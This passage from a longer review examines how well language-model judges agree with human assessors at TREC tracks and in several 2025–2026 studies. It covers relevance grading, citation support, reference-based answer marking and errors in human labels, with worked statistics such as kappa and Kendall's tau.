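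Extra material of this kind is probably common, because the collection consists of web pages that software cut into overlapping windows of ten sentences, regardless of content. The rule could therefore explain much of the disagreement, and it would make the models too strict, unlike most judges in earlier studies. Nobody has tested this, though it would only require running the same models with and without the rule. Even without new runs, a table comparing the models' grades with the assessors' would show whether the models tended to be one grade too low.

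### Agreement on rankings

The organisers also scored 46 search runs twice, once with the assessors' labels and once with labels from an ensemble of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 32B and two sizes of gpt-oss. This is probably the ensemble in the table above, though the overview does not say so. The published nDCG@30 scores give a tau of 0.92 between the two rankings. Only 41 of the 1,035 pairs of runs change order, and the same two runs come first and second in both rankings. In 2024, tau was 0.89.

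Clarke and Dietz's objection about the 2024 results also applies here. Among the ten runs that score highest on the assessors' labels, tau is only 0.51, with 11 of 45 pairs reversed. Ten of those 11 reversals are among the runs in fourth to ninth place, whose scores on those labels differ by at most 0.013. The 22 requests may be too few for the assessors' labels to separate these runs, so the reversals are weak evidence against the ensemble.

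The results also show no obvious sign of circular evaluation. One run re-ranked its passages with a model built on Qwen3 32B, which was also one of the judges. The ensemble's labels lowered this run's score by 0.03 and plain BM25's by 0.02.

Upadhyay and colleagues report that the two sets of labels agree more closely when the measure covers the first 100 results rather than the first 30, and much less closely on single requests. They consider the ensemble a reliable substitute for assessors for scoring whole runs.

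### When errors cancel

A judge with a kappa of 0.2 can rank systems correctly. In an invented example, the judge accepts 60 per cent of relevant passages and 40 per cent of irrelevant ones, whichever system returns them. Systems A and B each return 100 passages.

| System | Relevant passages | Relevant and accepted | Irrelevant and accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 16 | 52 |
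| B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The judge mislabels 40 per cent of the passages from A and B, and its kappa on them is 0.20. On average it still puts A ahead of B, but by 2 passages instead of the true 10. The errors cancel only over a large enough number of passages. With 100 passages per system, random errors would put B level with A or ahead of it about four times in ten. With 10,000 per system, this would happen about twice in a thousand.

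System C finds as many relevant passages as B, but all its irrelevant passages are on topic but do not answer the question, and the judge accepts 60 per cent of these. C therefore scores higher than A, although C is worse. Judging more passages would not correct the ranking, because the error consistently favours C. A search engine that is good at finding the right topic but poor at finding answers would benefit in the same way.

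Errors cancel more easily in TREC than in the example, for two reasons. First, many systems return the same passages, so a wrong label on a shared passage affects every system that returned it. Second, nDCG is less sensitive than plain kappa to grades that are all slightly too low. If a model graded every passage one lower than the assessor did, as the rule about extra material might cause it to, the two would agree only on passages the assessor graded 0, but the model would still put the passages in nearly the right order.

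### From relevance labels to scores for answers

Relevance labels also affect how the track scores written answers. A model extracts short facts, called nuggets, from every document with a grade of 1 or more, and marks the ones that a good answer must contain as vital. An answer's score is the share of vital nuggets that it fully supports. There are four versions of this scoring, and in the most manual one, assessors edit the nuggets and check the answers themselves. Twenty systems have scores from all four versions. The averages and taus below are calculated from the published figures, which have two decimal places.

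| Relevance labels | Nuggets | Check of the answers | Average score | Tau with the most manual version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Model, edited by assessors | Assessors | 0.25 | – |
| Assessors | Model, edited by assessors | Model | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Assessors | Model | Model | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Models | Model | Model | 0.32 | 0.82 |

Replacing the assessors' relevance labels with the models' did not make the ranking of whole systems worse. The models' labels reversed 15 of 190 pairs of systems and the assessors' labels reversed 19, which is too small a difference to favour either. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the assessors' labels improve agreement because the points in their plots are less scattered with them, but those plots include a separate point for each system on each request.

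One reason may be that nuggets come from every document graded 1 or higher. The set of source documents therefore changes only when a judge confuses 0 with a higher grade, not when it raises a near miss from 1 to 2.

The scores are less stable than the ranking. Switching to the models' relevance labels lowered the average retrieval score from 0.39 to 0.32. Letting a model check the answers against the edited nuggets raised the average nugget score from 0.25 to 0.34, because the model judged more often than the assessors that an answer contained a fact. Anyone reporting that a system covers a third of the vital facts would therefore need to say whether a model or human assessors checked the answers.

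### Judging reports on news articles

DRAGUN, another 2025 TREC track, was for systems that help readers decide whether to trust a news article. For each of 30 articles, each system proposed ten questions a careful reader should investigate and wrote a 250-word report with background on the article. In *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*, Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026) tested whether a model could take over the scoring.

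People wrote the criteria in this track. Three assessors researched each article independently, and one of them merged their notes into a list of up to ten questions with short answers, weighted by importance. An assessor then marked whether each report supported, partly supported, contradicted or did not address each answer. The model judge, gpt-oss-120b, received the same list and some examples that the assessors had labelled for the same article.

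| | Questions | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on labels | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Kappa | 0.472 | 0.50 |
| AC1 | 0.785 | 0.85 |
| Runs ranked | 33 | 26 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.678 | 0.872 |

Zhang and colleagues report AC1 because one label dominates. In the reports, 86.4 per cent of the assessors' marks were "does not address". A judge that always gave this mark would do about as well as the model on agreement and AC1, so only the kappa of 0.50 shows that the model does better.

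Kappa is nearly the same for questions and reports, while tau differs by almost 0.2. The way assessors scored the questions may explain part of the difference in tau. Assessors checked everything in the reports, but the budget limited them to comparing each question on their list with the one or two of a system's ten questions that two other models had picked as closest. Every other pair counted as a mismatch. The model judge compared all the pairs, so it could give credit for a good question that no assessor had seen.

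The tau of 0.872 is encouraging, but people had already done the hardest part by deciding what a good report should contain. This judge also fits the exception Soboroff allows, because it had labels and criteria from the assessors, which the competing systems did not have.

### TREC Auto-Judge

TREC tracks have mostly chosen their model judges separately, with little evidence that one is better than another. TREC Auto-Judge compares model judges across several tracks. NIST's *Call for Participation* lists it as a new track for 2026, after a pilot with the 2025 data.

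Auto-Judge uses the answers that systems submit to other tracks rather than running its own search task. The organisers remove the team names and pass the answers to participants before assessors have judged them. Each participant's judge scores the answers and ranks the systems, and the organisers later compare the results with the assessors' judgements. Since the labels do not exist when the judges run, no model can have been trained on them. Participants can also submit their judges as software, which lets the organisers rerun the judges on new systems or on text altered to mislead them.

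The proposal, by Dietz, Farzi and colleagues, in *TREC Auto-Judge*, lists three kinds of measure:

| What the organisers compare | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
| Rankings of systems | Kendall's tau, including tau among only the best systems |
| Labels for single answers | Kappa, Krippendorff's alpha, F1 |
| Choices between two answers | The same agreement measures, applied to preferences |

Dietz and colleagues planned to name the judge with the best average the overall winner and to recommend it for research where human assessment is not possible. The organisers also plan to report the separate figures, which will be more useful than the average because tau and kappa differed so widely in 2025.

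*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for some simple judges on the pilot data. Two language models graded each answer from 0 to 3 using a general prompt, which for the RAG track was UMBRELA's. A third judge used no language model and scored answers by their length and the words they shared with the request. The top-weighted version of tau counts the order of the best systems more heavily.

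| Judge | DRAGUN reports: tau | Top-weighted | RAG track answers: tau | Top-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words and length | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

On the news reports, counting words ranked the systems better overall than either language model did, though it was worse at ordering the best ones. Zhang and colleagues' judge reached 0.872 on almost the same set of reports. Its newer model may explain some of the difference, but the assessors' criteria and examples probably explain much of it. Both models in the table are old, and current ones might do better even with a general prompt.

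Results look better on RAGTIME, another pilot track, with a tau of up to 0.69 for the answers' coverage of required content. But a Llama model produced the official scores, and Llama 3.1 came closer to them than Qwen2.5 did. That tau therefore partly measures agreement between two related models.

*UNH @ Rag4Reports*, a student project by Tran, McCarthy and colleagues at the University of New Hampshire, suggests that a judge's agreement with people depends heavily on what the human scores measure. The team entered several judges in a 2026 challenge based on the RAGTIME data, with a reference ranking made by people. Their winning entry only checked whether cited documents supported the sentences that cited them, and had a tau of 0.56. A judge that checked answers against a list of required content had a tau of 0.30, not much more than the 0.22 for ranking answers by length. On the pilot data,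 the same content judge had a tau of 0.67 with scores for coverage and −0.05 with scores for citation support.

The main test had no published results by early December 2026. TREC Auto-Judge released answers from two 2026 tracks on 26 August and extended the deadline for judges from 30 September to 14 October. The human assessments were due only after the TREC conference, which NIST had scheduled for 16 to 20 November.

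## Judging answers: with a reference answer, with a cited passage, and with neither

A judge can mark a finished answer in three ways. It can decide whether the answer matches a reference answer that a person wrote or checked. It can decide whether the cited passage supports the answer. Or it can use only the question, the answer and some general criteria.

### One wrong answer under three tests

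*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) includes a question sent to South Korea's fire agency about whether an energy storage system needs its own water inlet or can share the one for the sprinklers. GPT-4o answered that the sprinkler standard applies and that the inlet can be shared. According to the agency, a different standard applies, and it requires a separate inlet.

GPT-4o's answer discusses inlets, cites a real standard and gives a clear recommendation, but it applies a rule for different equipment.

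| What the judge sees besides the question and answer | What it has to check | How the wrong answer could pass |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's answer | Whether the two answers agree | The judge would have to overlook that one says "separate" and the other "together" |
| The cited passage, here from the sprinkler standard | Whether the passage supports the answer | The passage is about inlets, so the judge may call it partial support |
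| Neither | Whether the answer is true | The judge may not know Korean fire rules and may go by how plausible the answer sounds |

In the study, the judge had the agency's answer and correctly rejected GPT-4o's.

### Official answers as the reference

Chae and colleagues collected 876 such questions with the agency's replies. Their judge, also GPT-4o, was given the question, the official answer and the new answer, and was told to accept the new one if it was "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer". To validate the judge, two of the researchers rated GPT-4o's answers with access to the official answer and the relevant regulations. Neither was a legal specialist, but their ratings agreed with a kappa of 0.88.

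| Share of all answers | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge's precision is 61.2 / 62.1, or 0.985, and its recall is 61.2 / 72.0, or 0.85, which gives an F1 of 0.91. The judge agrees with the human labels on 88.3 per cent of answers, against 55.3 per cent expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.74.

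This judge is too strict, unlike most of the passage judges in earlier sections. It almost never accepts a wrong answer, but 28 per cent of the answers it rejects are correct according to the raters. A system that answers 72 per cent of the questions correctly would score only 62 per cent.

The precision is high partly because most of the answers were correct. With the same recall and specificity, it would fall to about 0.75 if only one answer in ten were correct. It is also calculated from few errors. Chae and colleagues do not give the number of answers, but if they rounded the percentages to one decimal place, the smallest sample that fits has 325 answers, including three false positives.

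The paper explains the errors inconsistently. One passage attributes the judge's strictness to answers that are correct but lack detail, and another to answers that give more detail than a short official reply. The printed example is of the second kind. Someone asked whether any part of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air can go without fire detectors. The agency replied that the ramp may fall under an exemption for places where outside air flows through, and advised asking the local fire station. GPT-4o listed eight kinds of exempt place, including that one, without saying which applied to the ramp. The raters accepted the answer, but the judge rejected it. A strict reader could side with the judge, because the list is on topic but leaves the person to work out whether the ramp is exempt.

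The false positive printed in the paper is also debatable. The official answer to a question about inspections at military sites was to ask the Ministry of National Defense, but GPT-4o suggested asking the fire authorities. According to the paper's text, the answer is flawed because it doesn't name the ministry, but the note beside the example describes it as equivalent advice.

GPT-4o, acting as the judge, was strict with its own answers, although a model might favour its own work. Chae and colleagues use it to compare several models, but people checked only GPT-4o's answers, so nobody knows whether the judge is equally strict with the others. When each model received the correct regulations, the judge accepted 59 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 18 per cent of those from Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model. Yet Qwen3 8B's answers shared more wording with the official ones, scoring 39 on ROUGE-L,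 a measure of overlapping word sequences, against 26 for GPT-4o's. Similar wording is therefore a poor substitute for a judge here, even if the exact gap between the two models is uncertain.

### Answers made of several facts

Many answers contain several facts, some right and some wrong. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) mark each fact separately in *ListQA*. Their test has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, taken from Wikipedia tables. In the main test, the models answer from memory, but the matching step would work the same way if they used retrieved documents.

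A program pairs each item in the new list with at most one item in the reference list, choosing the pairs that share the most words overall. The open model GPT-OSS-120B then labels each paired item correct or incorrect. Unpaired items count as wrong. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran introduced this procedure because judging the whole list at once agreed poorly with human judgements. A judge that sees the full list tends to accept it if most items look plausible.

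People checked 3,313 items from three models' answers. The judge agreed with the human verdicts on 92.8 per cent of the items, with a kappa of 0.793. A rule that accepted an item if its word-overlap score was at least 0.5 agreed on 89.3 per cent, with a kappa of 0.735.

The gap looks small, but the two methods make different errors. Agreement and kappa together reveal roughly how many items each side accepted. If one also allows for the judge being slightly stricter than people, as the paper reports, people must have accepted about 23 per cent of the items. Precision and recall then follow approximately:

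| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Word overlap of at least 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The word rule is lenient because a wrong item can share most of its words with the right one. An item might name the correct stadium, city and home team but give the wrong opening year. The model judge rejects more of these wrong items, but it also rejects some correct ones.

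Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran rescored one model's answers to all 9,045 questions with a much smaller judge, Qwen 3.5 4B, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with those of GPT-OSS-120B. By contrast, small models did considerably worse than large ones at grading passages with UMBRELA. Comparing two short texts is probably a much easier task, although the two judges could also agree because they share errors.

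### Whether the cited passage supports the sentence

Few real questions come with a reference answer, but when a system cites its sources, its answer can be checked against the cited passages. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors on answers from 45 runs in the retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track. For each sentence of an answer, GPT-4o and the assessor read the first passage cited and judged whether it gave the sentence full, partial or no support.

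On 22 topics, the assessors worked from scratch and labelled 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage:

| Share of all pairs | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: none | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Assessor: partial | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Assessor: full | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

GPT-4o and the assessor agreed on 56 per cent of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.33. GPT-4o was clearly more lenient. It gave partial or full credit in 61 per cent of the cases where the assessor found no support.

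Topical near misses again account for some of this. According to Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4o can label a passage as partial support when the passage shares the sentence's theme but supports nothing in it. GPT-4o also confused related terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes ignored the end of a sentence. The scale allows such errors because a judge can give "partial" to any passage that seems related.

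The assessors made mistakes too. One answer said that Taylor Swift's understanding of relationships had evolved as she matured, making her "less naive and more discerning". The cited passage quotes a source saying "now she's way less naive". The assessor's label was "no support" and GPT-4o's was "partial support", which seems better.

On another 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. The table compares the two conditions. Kappa and the share in the third row are calculated from the published percentages. Weighted precision is the average support per citation, with half credit for partial support. Weighted recall is the average support per sentence, so sentences without a citation also lower it.

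| | From scratch | GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Unsupported sentences that GPT-4o credited | 61% | 48% |
| Tau between rankings of runs, weighted precision | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Tau between rankings of runs, weighted recall | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The higher agreement is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right more often, because an assessor who sees its label may accept it when unsure. The topics differed between the conditions, but GPT-4o used its three labels in similar proportions in both, so easier topics probably do not explain the whole increase. The assessors did not accept every label, and the most serious disagreement, where GPT-4o's label was full support and the assessor's was no support, was about as common in both conditions, at 6 per cent.

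Agreement on labels rose while agreement on the ranking of runs fell. A likely reason for the drop in ranking agreement is that errors have less chance to cancel out over 14 topics than over 22. On single topics, agreement on the order of the runs was slightly higher when the assessors saw GPT-4o's labels.

### A second human opinion

Thakur and colleagues then asked who was right when GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed. They drew about 15 disagreements from each topic, 537 in all, and had another person label them from scratch.

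| The independent person agreed with | From scratch | GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| The assessor | 31% | 37% |
| Neither | 18% | 11% |

In the condition without labels, the person's kappa was 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the assessor. Both kappas are lower than they would be over all pairs, because the sample excludes the 56 per cent of pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor had agreed. The −0.03 therefore does not imply that the assessor guessed. If the disputed pairs in the sample are typical, the person would agree with GPT-4o about 9 percentage points more often than with the assessor over all pairs.

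That result is still surprising, because the comparison treats the assessor's label as the truth. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors had apparently missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of some passages. In other cases, an assessor labelled a sentence as fully supported when the passage did not back it up, perhaps because they relied on their own knowledge of the subject.

The independent person may also have been more lenient. They labelled half of the disputed pairs as full support, whereas the assessors had labelled 47 per cent as no support. A lenient person will agree more with a lenient judge, as with the surgeons who graded textbook searches. One extra person's labels cannot establish which standard is right.

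Thakur and colleagues also gave the disputed pairs to Llama 3.1 405B. In the from-scratch condition, its labels had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o's and −0.20 with the assessors'. This agreement supports GPT-4o less strongly than the independent person's labels do, because two language models may be lenient in the same way.

### Supported sentences that answer little

For the 2025 track, Upadhyay and colleagues repeated the support check with GPT-OSS-120B on 17 requests. The model gave nearly every run a higher score than the assessors did. For the top 40 runs in the assessors' table, average weighted recall was 0.51 with the assessors' judgements and 0.65 with the model's.

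| Run | Weighted precision, assessors | Weighted precision, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| lg_nt_q4d12l3_c | 0.49 | 0.80 |

The model and human judgements ranked the runs fairly similarly. For weighted recall, they disagreed on the order of about 100 of the 780 pairs among those 40 runs, but only 4 of the 45 pairs among the best ten. The scores of the ten best runs are much further apart here than those of the best search runs of the same year. The order may not be reliable for any particular system, since the model raised the score of the third run in the table far more than most.

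A system can score high on support without answering the question. The run no-llm-refined had the best-supported sentences according to both the assessors and the model, but it came last of 20 systems in the most manual scoring of answers. It fully covered only 6 per cent of the facts that a good answer must contain. The system with the best coverage, at 39 per cent, had a weighted precision of only 0.36.

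The support test doesn't measure whether an answer addresses the question, and a better judge would not change that. A system that copies sentences from relevant-looking passages and cites them will score very well on support, even if the sentences answer a different question. In the water inlet example, an accurate summary of the sprinkler standard would receive full support.

### Criteria that leave more to judgement

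Even with a reference answer or a cited passage, a language model can still judge answers poorly if the criterion is vague. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-OSS-120B mark answers about British public health guidance, using a reference answer and the relevant passage of guidance. Two expert reviewers marked the same 100 answers on four yes/no criteria.

| Criterion | What the answer must do | Kappa between reviewers | Judge and reviewer 1 | Judge and reviewer 2 |
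|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Add nothing that is missing from the guidance | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Completeness | Include every key point needed for the question | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Factual consistency | State the guidance accurately, with its intended meaning | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Clarity | Make its main point clearly and in good English | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The judge did about as well as a second reviewer on faithfulness and somewhat worse on completeness. Its agreement with the reviewers was barely better than chance on factual consistency, which seems to matter most for health advice. Both intervals for that kappa include zero.

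Leniency is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. When two raters accept the same share of items, macro-F1 equals (1 + kappa) / 2. The published macro-F1 values for factual consistency, 0.53 and 0.59, fit that formula, so the judge and the reviewers seem to have passed similar shares of the answers, but they disagreed about which answers to pass. The reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.46, so the criterion is difficult but not meaningless.

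One possible explanation is that the judge can check faithfulness by looking for anything the answer adds to the guidance, and completeness by looking for points in the guidance that the answer omits. Judging "intended meaning" requires interpreting the guidance, and the reviewers' interpretation may depend on knowledge that the reference does not contain. Feldman and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they treat the judge's scores for factual consistency as only indicative.

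Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, tested an assistant that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three raters and GPT-5.4 marked its answers to 43 questions for correctness and groundedness (whether the policy documents support the answer), both on a scale from 0 to 2. The questions had reference answers, but the description of GPT-5.4's prompt mentions only the retrieved text, the marking scheme and three marked examples.

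An answer can be supported and still be inadequate. On the ten questions about the exam policy itself, the raters gave every answer full marks for groundedness but an average of only 1.37 for correctness. The judge was more lenient on correctness, averaging 1.44 over all 43 questions compared with the raters' 1.24. Weighted kappa between the judge and the raters was 0.144 for correctness and 0.400 for groundedness. The raters averaged 0.60 with each other on correctness, so a confusing scale alone does not explain the judge's low figure.

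The figures above are for answers generated by a compressed version of Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough for a university to run itself. Farinas and colleagues also tested the uncompressed model through another provider. The judge's kappa for correctness rose to 0.463, while its kappa for groundedness hardly changed. They think the judge agrees more with people when the answers are better. However, with only 43 questions, chance may account for part of the difference. The two set-ups also used different software for retrieval and prompting.

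The judge's scores would have misled a developer choosing between the two versions. The raters' average for correctness rose from 1.24 to 1.43 with the uncompressed model, while the judge's average rose only from 1.44 to 1.48 (1.48 is a mean over three runs). The judge scored the weaker version too high, so its averages missed most of the improvement that the raters found.

### How much the reference contributes

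Kappa is higher in the two studies that match answers to a reference (0.74 and 0.79) than for support at TREC 2024 (0.33) or for correctness in the first test of the exam assistant (0.14), but the gap can't be attributed to the reference alone because the studies differ in many other ways. The support task had three labels instead of two, and merging partial support with no support raises its kappa from 0.33 to 0.47. Chae and colleagues' raters also had the official answer, so they and the judge were comparing the same texts. The studies also used different judges, subjects and human labellers.

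Agreement varies just as much within single studies. Feldman and colleagues' judge always had a reference, but its kappa with the reviewers ranged from 0.06 to 0.71 depending on the criterion. In the exam study, changing the model and software moved the kappa for correctness by 0.32, even though the judge and marking scheme stayed the same.

None of the studies above had the same judge mark the same answers with and without the reference, so they cannot show how much the reference helped.

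Even such a test could not give a general value for a reference, because that value depends on the question. A reference can settle whether an answer about a water inlet is right. It can less easily do so for some of the questions in *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic* (Pellet, Perez and Puren, 2026), generated from French parliamentary debates and newspapers. About half of the 1,782 questions require the reader to connect separate sources. One asks how the press criticised the creation of university chairs in 1887 and how this contrasted with the minister's arguments. Two good answers may use different evidence, and a judge that follows the reference closely may reject one of them.

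Pellet and colleagues investigate how closely a model's judgements align with human ones, using a historian's judgements of the answers. A historian on the team also helped develop the prompts that generated the questions. Someone in that position knows the intent behind the questions, like the gold assessors in the study by Bailey and colleagues, but a second historian might mark the answers differently.

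A reference answer also has to be correct, because a judge that relies on a faulty one will reproduce its errors. When a judge without a reference rejects an answer that the expert accepted, the expert's label may be wrong.

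## When the human labels are wrong or incomplete

Every precision figure so far was calculated as if the expert's labels were correct. If an expert rejects a passage that does answer the question, a model judge that correctly accepts it is marked as having made a false positive. Any large set of labels contains some mistakes like this, in addition to ordinary disagreement between assessors. If there are enough of them, they partly explain the low precision of model judges.

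### Relevant passages with a grade of 0

In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu and de Jong had GPT-5.1 grade the 9,260 question-passage pairs of the 2019 Deep Learning track. The assessors' average grade was 0.79, while GPT-5.1's was 1.03 without reasoning and 1.23 with it. In 94 cases the assessor gave a 0 and the reasoning model gave a 3. Benescu and de Jong read these passages and judged that 89 were the assessor's mistakes and five were the model's.

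Two of the passages support them well, and a grade of 0 is plainly wrong for both. For "difference between a mcdouble and a double cheeseburger", one passage says "One slice of cheese instead of two" and also gives the difference in price. For "is cdg airport in main paris", another places the airport "near Roissy, 25 km to the north-east of Paris", the kind of detail that both of Parry and colleagues' relabellers required for a high grade.

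Other examples are less convincing. For "example of monotonic function", the passage describes a proportion that has "grown steadily and monotonically" from one election to the next. That is an example of something monotonic, so a 0 may be too low, but a 3 requires a passage to be about the query. For "how long is life cycle of flea", the passage says that adults live 7 to 10 days and lay their eggs on moist soil. The excerpt in the paper does not name the insect. Fleas usually lay their eggs on the animal they feed on, whereas fungus gnats lay theirs in damp soil, so the model and the reviewers may both have accepted a passage about a different insect. Benescu and de Jong count both cases as the assessor's mistakes, but the 3 could be wrong even if the 0 is too.

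The review's design also favoured the model. The authors judged the passages themselves, and the paper mentions no blinding or outside opinion. They knew that GPT-5.1 had given every one of these passages the top grade, and they already suspected that assessors overlook answers that don't resemble the question. They also re-read only passages that the model had accepted and the assessor had rejected, which could turn false positives into correct acceptances but could not reveal new errors by the model. They did not check whether the model had rejected good passages, or accepted bad ones that the assessor had also accepted.

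The 94 cases also explain little of the gap in grades. Raising all of them from 0 to 3 would lift the assessors' average from 0.79 to 0.82, still far below the model's 1.23. Most of the gap comes from milder disagreements, including many passages that the assessors graded 0 and the model graded 1. The review also provides no evidence about topical near misses, because the assessors had given none of the 94 passages a 1. The abstract says that the reasoning model's false positives are "primarily mistakes in annotations", which goes well beyond the cases reviewed. The paper later says, more cautiously, that its results do not definitively show that models can outperform human annotators.

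### Podcast transcripts

Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track*, had independent experts review disagreements on a very different collection. It consists of 100,000 podcasts that software transcribed and cut into two-minute segments, so the text contains transcription errors and a segment can begin mid-sentence. GPT-4o and four smaller open models were prompted to grade strictly and regraded about 18,300 query-segment pairs from the 2020 and 2021 tracks.

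| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 9,386 | 8,897 |
| Assessor gave 0, every model gave 2 or 3 | 234 (2.5%) | 1,014 (11.4%) |
| Assessor gave 2 or 3, models gave 0 | 11 | 28 |
| Tau between the models' and the assessors' system rankings | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.41 to 0.62 |

The models, the prompt and the podcasts were the same in both years, so the jump in 2021 probably comes from the new topics or from the assessors. A single assessor judged each topic, so anyone who misread a topic could have produced dozens of wrong labels.

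In 826 pairs, the TREC assessor and the majority of the models were three grades apart, the widest gap possible. Mansour and colleagues drew 22 of these at random and had three senior search researchers judge them independently. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67 to 0.82 among the three experts, 0.71 to 0.86 between each expert and the models, and −0.55 to −0.77 between each expert and the TREC assessors.

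The experts clearly sided with the models. The negative values add little to the positive ones, because in every sampled pair one side had given a 0 and the other a 3, so anyone who agreed with the models had to disagree with the assessors. The agreement among the three experts is more persuasive, because it makes it unlikely that the result came from a lucky guess or one lenient reviewer.

Still, 22 pairs is a very small sample, and disagreements in the opposite direction were so rare that it may not have included any. The TREC assessors could also listen to the recording and read the text around the segment, but the paper does not report whether the three experts could. If the experts saw only the segment's transcript, they may have agreed with the models partly because they had the same limited information.

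The review also does not explain why BM25 rose from 18th place to 9th under one model's labels in the 2021 ranking of systems. The assessors may have underrated it, or the models may have given credit for shared words, as some did in the controlled tests.

### Answers in passages that nobody marked

Human labels can mislead even when every one is correct, because nobody can read half a million passages for every question. Evaluators usually count unread passages as irrelevant. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) show in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* that this assumption does more damage as search systems improve.

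Their main data set is RECOR (Ali, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026). Software turned long questions from public forums and an earlier benchmark into conversations of several short turns. Each turn has about two passages marked as supporting its answer, and the other passages in the collection, about 504,000, count as negatives. For five of the eleven subject areas, the team had GPT-4o write queries about unhelpful aspects of the question's topic, then collected matching web pages as negatives. These were meant to be on topic but not to help answer the question. Software removed duplicates and passages that shared too much wording, but the paper describes no check on whether the remaining passages contained the answer.

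A question-answering system should decline to answer when its search finds nothing useful. To score this, an evaluator needs to know whether the retrieved passages contain an answer. A convenient shortcut is to check whether human experts marked any of the top five passages as relevant. If they marked none, the evaluator labels the set "no answer" and rewards a system that declines.

Kochergin and Konovalov tested the shortcut on 858 turns with four search systems. Two language models, phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, read each set of five passages and decided whether it supported the reference answer. In the table, precision is the share of sets labelled "no answer" that really lacked one, excluding sets that supported only part of the answer.

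| Search system | nDCG@10 | Sets without a marked passage | Precision by Qwen3-14B | Precision by phi-4 | Precision by blind audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, latest question only | 0.18 | 72% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| BM25, with the conversation so far | 0.44 | 35% | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| BM25, with queries expanded by a language model | 0.55 | 23% | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| The same, plus a search by meaning | 0.59 | 18% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

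A weak search system often misses the marked passages because it retrieves irrelevant ones, so it usually misses the answer too, and the "no answer" label is mostly right. A better system finds a marked passage for most turns, which removes those turns from the "no answer" group. In a larger share of the turns that remain, the system returned the same information in an unmarked passage. Among the sets labelled "no answer", phi-4 classified 28 per cent as containing the answer for the weakest system and 72 per cent for the strongest.

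Kochergin and Konovalov traced the sources of these answers for the third system in the table. They found 41 per cent in a passage collected as a negative for the same question, 19 per cent in a passage marked for another turn of the conversation, 14 per cent in a near copy of a marked passage, and 13 per cent in another part of the same web page.

One user asked why glucose meters detect only glucose and not other sugars. The search returned a passage explaining that the meter relies on an enzyme that is "very specific for only D-glucose". A marked document contained the same passage word for word, but the search returned the unmarked copy. The shortcut would therefore penalise a system for giving the correct answer and reward it for declining to answer.

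Precision fell partly because sets that really lack an answer become rarer as search improves. But Youden's J, which does not depend on prevalence, also fell, from 0.52 to 0.15 by phi-4's labels, so the shortcut itself became worse at distinguishing these sets from the rest.

These results depend on language models to judge whether the passages contain an answer, and a model that accepts on-topic passages without an answer would produce the same pattern. The blind audit was meant to test for this. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 250 sets in shuffled order, with no indication of which search system had produced each set or whether it contained a marked passage. Two runs with different instructions agreed on 97 per cent of the sets, and a third run settled the rest. The audit supports the finding of a decline, but no person took part in it, and the 97 per cent measures only one model's consistency with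 itself. All three models also saw the reference answer, which might make any of them too lenient.

Two other checks are more convincing. Kochergin and Konovalov had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer the questions using the passages. When phi-4 had found an answer in an unmarked set, Qwen3-4B answered correctly 62 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent without any passages. Passages that nearly answered the question could hardly have helped that much. Qwen3-4B also answered 23 to 30 per cent correctly from the unmarked sets in which phi-4 had found no answer, so phi-4 may sometimes have been too strict.

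The other check used MTRAG, a collection in which human annotators marked passages and which has no specially collected negatives. By phi-4's labels, precision fell from 0.72 with the weakest search system to 0.50 with the best. For the best system, phi-4 found an answer in 109 sets that had no marked passage. In 56 of those sets, the answer came only from passages the annotators had never seen for that question.

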